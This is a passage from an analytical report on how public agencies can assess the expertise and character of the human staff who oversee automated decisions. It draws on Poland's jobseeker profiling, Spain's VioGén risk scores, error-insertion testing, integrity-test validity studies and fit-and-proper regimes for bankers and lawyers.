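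Johann Laux, a scholar of law and AI, applied the tradition of Hume to oversight. He borrowed the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can rely on a government partly because elections, courts and a free press provide checks in case officials fail. Laux proposed treating overseers the same way, and distinguished two reasons to distrust them: they may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The EDPS summarises his six principles, which would work roughly as follows in a benefits agency.

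- **Justification.** The agency publishes its reasons for using the system and the results it expects.
- **Periodic mandates.** Auditors and review panels serve limited terms, so that they do not grow too close to the organisation they check.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide difficult cases, which weakens the influence of one person's bias or private interest.
- **Limited institutional competence.** No oversight body has such a broad mandate that it can monopolise decisions.
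- **Justiciability and accountability.** Applicants can challenge the decision, and the quality of the oversight behind it, in court.
- **Transparency.** The agency discloses how oversight works, whether it relies on AI itself, and how well overseers performed in tests.

None of these requires a judgement about anybody's character. Collective decisions show how that could work. Suppose each caseworker would carelessly confirm 30% of wrongful refusals, and a refusal needs the agreement of two caseworkers who decide independently. Both would confirm only

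0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the wrongful refusals. The agency has cut the damage by more than two-thirds without finding a single better caseworker. But if both skip the same files because both have the same quota, the second signature achieves nothing.

Laux acknowledges that rotation protects auditors from capture but may remove them just as they learn the job, and that groups can reinforce their members' mistakes. He also thinks two people are too few to learn much from each other, so a third would be better if the purpose is accuracy. He expects his principles to help more reliably with bad incentives than with incompetence.

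Pettit's objection applies to some of Laux's proposals more than others. Requiring a second reader or a fixed term implies no accusation against anyone. Personal liability for negligent overseers, which Laux also considers, might lead caseworkers to do whatever is easiest to defend. Some of the principles also depend on the honesty they are meant to make unnecessary. For example, publishing test results does not help if the manager who reports them leaves out the bad ones.

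### Evidence before use

Green takes the institutional approach further by asking whether the agency should use the system at all. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions based solely on automation, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He thinks all of them assume that people can provide the oversight expected of them.

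Better overseers would help only up to a point. Green argues that policies often ask for both consistent rules and flexible discretion without saying which takes priority. In a criminal sentencing case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Consulting the score makes sense only if it may change some sentences, and even a judge of excellent character would be unsure when it may.

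An overseer also cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. Someone who corrected every misidentification by a facial recognition system would make it more accurate, and might make it easier for the police to defend a use of surveillance that should not exist. Green thinks effective oversight could weaken the case against such systems by making them seem safe.

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency must justify the system in writing. It must rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. Adding up deposits for the rent benefit takes little discretion, so a well-tested system could do most of it. Applying the hardship clause takes a great deal, so people should decide those cases unless research shows that a system improves their decisions. If people are to oversee the system, the agency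 must show by experiment that they can do so, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after a public report, a public meeting and a vote by the city council. After approval, the agency would continue to track overrides and check whether the system weakens its staff's sense of moral agency.

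Character criteria could make it easier to blame overseers for a flawed system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than those who used it. An agency that certified its overseers' integrity would have another way to reassure the public before a mistake, and could blame a caseworker's character after one.

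Green's demand for evidence applies to character criteria too. An agency could select half of its new overseers partly for character and the others for expertise alone, then compare the two groups' hit rates and false override rates. Levitina reports no such comparison. But a trial may not reproduce the pressures that integrity is supposed to withstand, because its caseworkers know that researchers are watching and have no manager who resents overrides.

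### Poland's profiling of jobseekers

Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, shows how much an overseer's good intentions can achieve without real authority. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the system, used in job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The algorithm combined 24 pieces of information, some from registration and the rest from an interview in which staff matched each answer to an option on a list. It put about two-thirds of people in the second category, which received the most help, and around 30% in the third, which was offered little. The third category included many people with disabilities, chronic illness or addictions.

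According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in the third category lost access to most employment programmes and could not appeal against the result. Their best protection was the adviser, who could reject the computer's choice. In early statistics, advisers did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

Advisers deferred to the system even when they were critical of it. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to explain why critical staff still hesitated to override it, and finds that the policy and the organisation of the offices both played a part. AlgorithmWatch mentions a lack of time and fear of what supervisors would do if someone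 later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds heavy workloads, poor training and unclear rules, and reports that the managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides were afraid of scrutiny from above.

Suppose a bookkeeper with chronic back pain registers because he wants a job and also needs health insurance. The form allows only one main reason, and choosing insurance would make him count as less employable. An adviser who cares about him can honestly choose the job, since both reasons are true. This takes attention and goodwill but no special authority.

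If the system still puts the bookkeeper in the third category, the adviser has to override it and justify the decision in writing, which they would not have to do if they accepted the result. In an office that forbids overrides, even an adviser of great integrity cannot change the category. They can object, report the problem or resign, but the bookkeeper will not get a training place that week.

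Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. An adviser could enter answers that produced the category they wanted, much as some of Milgram's participants pretended to raise the voltage. The low override rate may therefore make advisers look more submissive than they were. But bad rules can bring an adviser's benevolence into conflict with their integrity. A false answer could help the bookkeeper, but it would also leave a record in which the system appears to have been right, hiding the fault from everyone who might have fixed it.

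A simple model shows why authority matters so much. An adviser corrects a wrong category only if they notice the error, are willing to act and have permission. Suppose the system wrongly classifies 1,000 people. Advisers notice 60% of the errors, are willing to act on half of those, and have a manager who permits it in one case out of five. They correct

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 60

| Change | Errors corrected |
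|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Every adviser is willing to act | 120 |
| Managers permit every override | 300 |
| Both | 600 |
| Every adviser is willing, managers forbid overrides | 0 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever all three conditions are necessary. Once managers permit overrides, better character leads to 300 more corrected errors instead of 60. In practice, permission also makes advisers willing to act more often, because they no longer fear a supervisor.

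AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively decided in many local offices, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment, depending on the organisational culture. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same system, groups the influences on advisers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Professionalism could include some personal standards. Neither source compares the character of advisers in different offices, so the Polish case can show that authority was necessary but not that character was unimportant.

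Advisers could not fix some of the system's problems. Internal ministry documents show that officials had calibrated the formula to place 60% of people in the second category and 20% in each of the others, partly for practical and economic reasons. An adviser who moved the bookkeeper into a better category did not create another training place. Other institutions brought the system to an end. A digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, obtained the scoring rules after a court case, state auditors found that the system could discriminate, and the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data the system used. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

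### Screening and institutional checks together

Poland's experience is strong evidence against selecting overseers for character instead of reforming institutions. An agency that can fund only one should give its overseers time, authority and protection from reprisals, because these help overseers of every character. If selection for character replaces these measures, it does less good than they would, and the argument's last premise fails.

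The premise is stronger if an agency can both use institutional checks and select for character, because the two catch different failures. An auditor can see that a caseworker overrides 1% of refusals, or refuses foreigners more often, but can't easily see that the caseworker thought of phoning the woman about her R1,000 and decided not to bother. Checks also rely on records, so a caseworker who writes "reviewed" on unopened files deprives every auditor, court and panel of the facts. Character matters most in this unrecorded part of the work, while institutional checks matter most where decent people make the same mistake or where only the bravest would defy a manager's orders.

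Selection for character therefore has a limited role, and it still lacks direct evidence. The case for it is that willing and unwilling overseers with the same skills behave differently, which is well established, and that their usual conduct is stable over many files, for which the evidence is moderately good. This case would be strongest for overseers who work alone, leave few traces and already have the power to act, and weak for an adviser in a Polish job centre whose manager had banned overrides. Even where the case is strong, the benefit has to exceed the harm of rejecting good candidates by mistake, and that depends on how accurately a deployer can tell good candidates from bad ones.

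## How expertise and character could be assessed

Assessment should begin with performance, because a deployer can observe fairly directly how many of the system's errors an overseer catches but can only infer the overseer's character. Measuring performance requires cases where the deployer already knows the right answer. Ordinary work supplies few of these, because nobody discovers most of the errors an overseer misses.

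### Inserting known errors

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends placing known errors in otherwise verified cases when natural errors are too rare for testing. A benefits agency could take a closed file that two senior caseworkers have checked, add a loan that the system wrongly counts as income, and put the resulting refusal into a caseworker's queue. Overriding the refusal counts as a hit, and confirming it counts as a miss. Either way, the software removes the file before any letter goes out.

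The queue also needs files on which the agency knows the system is right, to measure the false override rate.

Airports use the fictional threats of Threat Image Projection to assess screeners as well as train them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million such threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that tests with inserted errors measure something that matters in real work.

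Screeners did worse on the real items, however, finding them in 79% of the covert tests. One reason may be that some projected images look artificial. Screeners at another airport said this of about a third of the images they saw. Caseworkers might likewise recognise an inserted file because it lacks the usual stray letters and scanned envelopes. Results from inserted files can still be used to compare how well caseworkers catch errors, but they may overstate how many real errors caseworkers catch.

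An inserted file also has no real applicant for the caseworker to phone, and a call is often the only way to find out that a deposit was a loan. To test whether caseworkers call, an agency would need its own version of the covert test, with a colleague playing the applicant.

When a caseworker misses an error, the agency can't tell from that alone whether they didn't know the rule or didn't look. It could give the same person similar files in an announced test with plenty of time. If they catch 80% of the errors there but only 50% in the daily queue, lack of knowledge is not the main problem. The cause could be workload or motivation, and a few weeks with a shorter queue would help distinguish the two.

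Gan and Gan also suggest testing people without the automated system, because their own skill may decline while the results they achieve with the system still look good. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. A test passed on appointment may therefore be a poor guide to an overseer's skill three years later. US nuclear regulation offers a model for repeated assessment. Reactor operators take an operating test every year and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

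### Measuring sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to recognise errors from their readiness to override. It assumes that each file gives the overseer some amount of evidence that the output is wrong, and that they override when the evidence passes a certain threshold. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

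*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve below which a share *p* of the values lies. Half the values lie below 0, so *z*(0.5) = 0. An overseer who overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often has a *d*′ of 0, however many errors they catch. For overseer A from the earlier example, who had a hit rate of 0.6 and a false override rate of 0.02,

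*d*′ = 0.25 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.31

after rounding. The table adds the other two overseers and the errors that remain after each has reviewed 10,000 decisions.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False override rate | *d*′ | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 390 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 675 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 445 |

B is slightly better than C at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but leaves 230 more errors because B overrides on too little evidence. If B required more evidence, so that the hit rate fell to 0.3 with the same *d*′, the false override rate would fall to about 0.8% and about 423 errors would remain, fewer than C leaves. B may therefore have less need of another course on the system than of clearer instructions about when to override. A deployer should check both sensitivity and the break-even condition, which shows whether an overseer's actual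 overrides do more good than harm.

Workplace pressures can also affect the threshold. Gaube and colleagues observe that the negative consequences overseers expect from errors and from interventions affect how they interpret the evidence. A caseworker whose manager resents overrides may recognise as many errors as a colleague elsewhere but act on fewer.

Airport screeners differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) studied 333 cabin baggage screeners. Individual screeners raised an alarm on between 0% and 19% of bags without a projected threat. These are not exact false alarm rates, because some of those bags may have contained real prohibited items. Still, two screeners with the same hit rate could differ a lot in skill if one raised many more false alarms. The data were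 better for checked baggage, where the software could show complete images of bags known to be harmless. An agency can test its overseers in the same way with verified files.

### How many files a test needs

A few inserted errors say little about one person. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, a test needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

cases. For a hit rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives

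*n* = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.2

so the agency needs 93 inserted errors. A caseworker who reviews 32 files a day, of which 3% contain an inserted error, sees about one a day and would need almost five months to see 93.

A margin of 10 points would be too wide to be useful for the false override rate, because overseers in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 0.6, did more harm than good once they overrode about 3.2% of correct outputs. Estimating a false override rate near 2% to within one point takes 753 correct files. Gan and Gan make a similar point about *d*′, which in their example has a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases. That is too large to distinguish A from B reliably. With 400 correct cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

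Comparing people takes even more data than roughly estimating one person's hit rate. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level at the airport took an average of 214 projected images per screener. A caseworker who received one inserted error a day would need about a working year to see that many.

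Easy tests make this worse, because they show smaller differences between people. As the screeners' average hit rate rose towards 90% and above, those differences shrank, and by the last half-year it took 324 images to reach the same reliability. An agency should therefore replace inserted errors that almost everyone catches. Inserting errors more often would give results sooner, but it would also make the test less like the real job, because people are better at finding things that occur frequently.

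The agency can pool results to learn whether an office as a whole catches errors, and it can do this long before it can rank individuals. If the whole office did poorly, the agency would also have reason to examine the office's workload and rules before blaming anyone's character.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Agencies usually know, without running any test, how often their staff accept the system's output. The best-known example comes from VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Officers enter the answers to a questionnaire, and the software scores the risk from none to extreme. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police may occasionally check discreetly on women with the lowest scores, while those with the highest receive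 an alarm button. Officers can raise a score if they think the risk is greater.

The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed the VioGén system in 95% of cases. The audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took that figure from a 2014 study and did not measure it again. Spanish officials also gave The New York Times a figure of about 95% for *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let the system decide for them.

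That may be true, but the 95% cannot establish it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong. An officer who changes exactly those 50 agrees with the system 95% of the time and has a hit rate of 100%. Another officer who changes 50 correct scores and none of the wrong ones also agrees 95% of the time, with a hit rate of zero. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false override rate, then

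agreement rate = 1 − [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

so one agreement rate fits many combinations of the other three figures.

If an agency knows how often the system errs, the number of scores an officer changes sets an upper limit on the share of errors the officer could have caught. If 200 of the 1,000 scores were wrong, an officer who changed only 50 could have caught at most a quarter of them. For VioGén, however, nobody can look up which scores were wrong. The New York Times reports that about 14% of the women the system rated at low risk reported being harmed again. But a low score can be a reasonable estimate even if violence follows, and a high score can be right even if police protection prevents violence.

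In a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. This is a strong reason to examine how officers handle low scores, but it does not show how many of the 55 cases contained evidence that should have led officers to raise the score. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

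Agreement rates are still useful as a warning. If a caseworker's rate rises from 94% to 100% in the month after a new quota, someone should find out why.

### Matched files for impartiality

To test impartiality, an agency can take a file with a wrong automated refusal and prepare two versions that differ only in a protected attribute such as nationality. It then gives the versions to different caseworkers, or to the same caseworkers months apart, and compares how often they override the refusal in each version.

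Impartiality also covers which files a caseworker examines closely, so the agency should record how caseworkers handle each file as well as the outcome. It could compare how often they phone the applicant, how many documents they open, and how long they wait for a missing payslip.

A small difference in one caseworker's results could easily be chance. Suppose caseworkers correct 60% of wrongful refusals for citizens and 50% for foreigners. Measuring this gap to within 10 points takes about

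3.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 189

files of each version. One caseworker would take a long time to see that many, and would probably notice the duplicates. Twenty caseworkers could review ten of each version in a few weeks. The method is therefore much better at finding a pattern in an office than at certifying that a particular person is impartial.

Matched files can also reveal partiality towards the employer. The agency inserts equal numbers of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals that are about equally hard to spot. A caseworker who catches 80% of the wrongful approvals but only 40% of the wrongful refusals is protecting the applicants less well than the budget. The gap may result from a manager's instruction, so the agency should compare whole teams before attributing it to an individual.

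### Scenarios and written reasons for prudence

A situational judgement test could use the case of the cleaner whose employer paid September's wages two days early. The options might be to confirm the refusal, approve the benefit at once, ask for a payslip, or send the file to a manager.

Asking candidates what a caseworker *should* do tests their knowledge, while asking what they *would* do is meant to reveal their tendencies. But a candidate who knows the right answer can give it to both questions and then behave differently when the queue is long.

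A scenario is not necessarily more revealing than a direct question. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* reports on a scenario test of dependability whose scores correlated at −0.34 with misconduct against the organisation, compared with −0.53 for a self-report questionnaire on the same trait. The scenario test did better on only one outcome, the share of an income goal that people reached.

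Written reasons bring the assessment closer to actual decisions. Reviewers could read a sample of a caseworker's explanations without knowing who wrote them and check them against the file. If an explanation mentions a payslip, the log should show that the caseworker opened it. Checking the log helps distinguish real reasons from ones the caseworker made up afterwards.

Reviewers need testing as well. Suppose two reviewers each pass 80% of the explanations and agree on 80% of them. This sounds respectable, but if both had passed 80% at random they would have agreed on

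0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how much reviewers agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could. If reviewers agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. An agency with reviewers like these would have to improve its marking scheme before it used their marks to make decisions about anyone's career.

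### What integrity tests predict

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use mostly to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Some use direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty or about past behaviour, and others use questions about personality traits such as reliability. Researchers express a test's validity as the correlation between its scores and a measure of behaviour at work. A correlation of 0 means that the scores do not predict behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

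*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations and produced the most favourable of the main estimates, a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) examined 104 studies and found a validity of only 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour such as theft.

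The two teams disagreed about which studies to count. In a later reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues reported that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their criteria. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected that the newer analysis used an incomplete database and included scales that were not integrity tests.

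Validity also varied with the source of the data. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Publishers may have better tests or more complete data, but they also have a commercial interest in good results. For counterproductive behaviour, validity was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the information came from employee records, and 0.11 when other people reported it. Records miss undiscovered misconduct, so 0.15 may be too low. But people who describe themselves favourably in a test may also do so when asked about their conduct, which would make 0.42 too high.

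In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present revised estimates, first published in 2022, of how well many selection methods predict job performance. They argue that earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its staff differ little on the test, and the correlation between their scores and performance understates how well the test would predict performance among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had almost never hired on the basis of that test. Large adjustments did not make sense for most of these studies, though they did for studies of applicants.

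The table gives the 1998 validity estimates and the revised ones, all for overall job performance. Validity should exceed the value in the last column in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
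| Situational judgement test | – | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Integrity tests predict performance reasonably well on average, but their results vary so much that an agency can't assume the average applies to it. Sackett and colleagues observe that methods designed for a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. This favours giving a caseworker a work sample test with realistic files over asking how honest they are. But work samples and job knowledge tests suit experienced candidates better than recruits who have yet to learn the job.

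None of these figures concerns overseers of automated decisions. Many of the studies used supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may give the highest rating to the caseworker who clears the most files. Colleen Taylor, who warned that Robodebt was taking money from vulnerable people, might not have received high ratings from managers who wanted the scheme to continue. Before using an integrity test, an agency should check whether the scores predict what share of inserted errors caseworkers catch or how truthfully they record what they reviewed.

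### Faking

Applicants have a reason to give the answers an employer wants. A dishonest caseworker can deny ever having recorded work they did not do, while an honest one may remember an occasion and admit it. A test that relies on such admissions can therefore penalise candour, one of the traits the agency hopes to find.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, an earlier report on the 1993 research, cautions that studies of existing staff may overestimate how well integrity tests predict counterproductive behaviour in selection. One possible reason is that existing staff have less to gain from faking if their answers won't affect their jobs. The 1993 team did find that the tests retained some validity among real applicants, even when it excluded self-reported misconduct. Faking therefore does not make the tests worthless, but it can change which applicants score highest.

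An agency can make faking harder by asking for details it can verify, telling applicants it will check them, and giving more weight to what other people observed. It can also ask applicants to choose between statements that sound equally good, so that the favourable answer is harder to guess. Diligence is harder to fake when the agency inserts errors into some files, because a caseworker who doesn't know which files are tests has to review all of them well.

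### Interviews, references and conduct records

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a scale set in advance. To assess integrity, an agency might ask candidates about a time when they could not finish a task properly before the deadline, and what they told their manager. A good answer would describe what they left undone, whom they informed and what consequences they faced, since talking about the importance of honesty is not evidence that a candidate is honest.

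The validity of 0.42 for structured interviews comes from interviews about many aspects of a job, so it does not apply specifically to questions about integrity. Persuasive speakers may also invent a good story. To check for this, interviewers can ask who else was involved and then put the same question to a referee.

Sackett and colleagues give no estimate for references or conduct records. References can be too favorable because candidates choose people who like them, and an employer may praise someone it wants to lose. Specific questions should help, such as asking a former manager whether a caseworker ever reported their own mistake. The manager may know the answer, whereas a general question like "Is this person trustworthy?" invites a polite yes.

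A recent and serious finding in a conduct record, such as proven falsification of files, is stronger evidence than a poor questionnaire score because it records something the person did. But a clean record may only mean that nobody checked, and someone may have a bad record because they annoyed a manager by refusing an improper instruction. So the agency needs to know what the person did and who investigated it, not just whether there was a complaint.

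### Screening 1,000 applicants

Even a fairly good test makes many mistakes when the conduct it looks for is rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply to become overseers and 50 of them would abuse the role, for example by falsifying reviews or refusing certain groups. If a character test catches 60% of these 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants, it flags 125 people, 95 of them wrongly.

| Test result | Would abuse the role | Would not | Total |
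|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flagged applicants, or 24%, would abuse the role. If the agency rejects everyone the test flags, about three out of four of those rejections will be mistaken. The test will also miss 20 of the 50 applicants who would abuse the role.

The invented figures in the table are fair to existing tests, because the correlation between being flagged and abusing the role is about 0.33, close to Van Iddekinge and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour. The comparison is rough, because their estimate includes statistical corrections and uses full scores instead of a pass mark. Their estimate is 0.15 when the behaviour is measured from employee records. At that correlation, a test that wrongly flagged the same 95 people would catch only about 16 of the 50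 who would abuse the role.

The agency would still benefit from the bar. Among the 875 applicants who pass, 2.3% would abuse the role, compared with 5% of all applicants. If the agency filled 200 posts at random from those who passed, it would expect to appoint about five abusers instead of ten. An employer with plenty of candidates might accept that trade-off, but the burden falls on the 95 suitable people who fail and may never learn why. If other agencies use the same test, it could exclude them from the whole profession.

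A second assessment would reduce the number of wrongful rejections. Suppose the agency gives the 125 flagged applicants a structured interview that also catches 60% of abusers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the interview's mistakes are independent of the questionnaire's, the agency would reject 18 abusers and about 10 other people. Nearly two-thirds of the rejections would be correct, but 32 of the 50 abusers would now get through. The result would be worse if the applicants who fooled the questionnaire also fooled the interviewers.

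A flag is therefore better used as a reason to ask further questions than as a bar to the role. Serious, proven misconduct can still be a bar, because it does not require predicting conduct from a score. For everyone else, the agency could rely more on a probationary period in which it inserts errors and checks written reasons, within the limits that employment and data protection law place on testing staff. Probation would also give the agency information about people with mixed traits, who would never plan to abuse the role but may become careless when the queue is long.

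### Checklists and experiments

Regulators also need a way to check whether a deployer's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the deployer has told overseers about automation bias, trained them in the system's limits and given them a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers measured whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs.

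Checklists are easy to use, but ineffective oversight may still pass. A caseworker can complete the training and still confirm every automated refusal. Experiments provide better evidence, but they require people with research skills, and results from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office. The deployer may also have to repeat the experiments when the system or the staff change. Neither approach settles what counts as an error when people disagree about fairness.

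Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, a deployer could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. If an agency met every item while its caseworkers missed nine errors out of ten, this rule would never call for an experiment. Regularly inserting errors would avoid the problem by making the experiment part of the daily routine.

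The EDPS checklist of May 2026 combines the two to some extent. It includes regularly inserting anomalies, recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and periodically testing their decisions without the system. Institutions should also track error detection rates, how often operators override the system, and how often they agree with one another. The override rate has the same weakness as VioGén's 95%, and a manager who made it a target could get more overrides without catching more errors.

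The checklist's ethics training and competency matrix do not test character. The matrix sets out the features an institution looks for in candidates, and the checklist places it under expertise in the relevant field. An institution could add integrity to its matrix, but it would have to specify what counts as evidence of integrity, such as a scored interview answer that a referee has confirmed.

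## Professions and offices that already require good character

An agency that wants evidence of its overseers' integrity can look at how others have tried to assess character. Bank supervisors, bar examiners and judicial appointment bodies have run character tests for decades, and hospital ethicists have had to decide whether to introduce one. Some of the people they assess resemble overseers because their job may require them to contradict the organisation that pays them.

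### Fit and proper bankers

The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses whether new board members of the euro area's large banks are "fit and proper". JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments* lists the ECB's five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and the suitability of the board as a whole. The appointing bank first vets its own candidate and sends its evidence to the supervisor. The ECB may then interview the candidate.

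Under the European guidelines that have applied since the end of 2021, a manager is presumed to be honest and of good repute unless there are objective grounds to think otherwise, such as a conviction, an investigation or a dismissal from a position of trust.

Independence of mind is more demanding. Under the same guidelines, managers should have the courage and conviction to challenge their colleagues' proposals and resist groupthink. A bank should judge this partly from how the person has behaved, especially inside the bank. The caseworker reviewing the R1,000 deposit needs much the same quality, but may show it only in files that nobody reads rather than in meetings with others, as a director does.

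ESMA and EBA's *Consultation paper joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability* (2026), from the EU's securities and banking authorities, covers expertise and good character in separate sections. According to PwC Legal, the banking authority also published draft standards for the minimum content of the questionnaires, CVs and internal assessments that banks must submit. The guidelines also cover "key function holders", who include the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit. Like overseers of automated decisions, these people work for the organisation they check. Under EU banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without the approval of the board in its supervisory role, which gives that person some protection.

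Supervisors can approve a candidate with conditions. The law firm Chetcuti Cauchi Advocates lists training, giving up an outside post and a probationary period below board level among the conditions that the ECB most often attaches. Supervisors can also reassess a manager after approval. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* explains that legal proceedings against a manager can trigger a reassessment even while an appeal is pending, if the facts are clear enough, and that in extreme cases the manager may lose the post. People who disagree with an ECB decision can challenge it before the ECB's Administrative Board of Review and the EU's General Court.

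The UK's regime for banks, which began in 2016, covers many more people. Its criteria are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Regulators approve the most senior managers in advance. For a larger group whose work could do significant harm, the bank must certify every year that each person is fit and proper, using references covering the previous six years. A senior manager can challenge a regulator's refusal in the Upper Tribunal. An employee whose bank withholds a certificate receives written reasons, but must rely mainly on employment law to contest the decision.

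Bans from British finance usually rest on specific conduct. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority banned Jonathan Burrows, a managing director at the fund manager BlackRock, who had repeatedly dodged train fares on his commute. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld a ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Staley's case is the more useful precedent for overseers, because a false review record defeats the purpose of oversight much as a false statement to a regulator does in financial supervision. Burrows's fare dodging was also dishonest, but it is less closely related to an overseer's work.

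### The American lawyers' test

Anyone who wants to practise law in the United States must show "good moral character" and pass an examination. *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)* (Levin, 2023) describes how character is assessed. State boards of bar examiners, usually agencies of the state courts, judge applicants' character with the help of volunteer lawyers. Many use a 36-page application with 45 questions about matters such as arrests, debts and past employment. If an answer worries them, they may investigate further, interview the applicant or hold a formal hearing. Applicants carry the burden of proof. They can ask the state's highest court to review a refusal, but some of these courts uphold the refusal if any evidence supports it.

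*Moral Character as a Professional Credential* (1985), by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, is the classic study of this test. Rhode interviewed bar examiners across the country and found that 41% of jurisdictions had refused nobody on character grounds. The overall refusal rate was about 0.2%. Nearly every applicant could produce good references, and most examiners said that employers' comments rarely or virtually never helped them.

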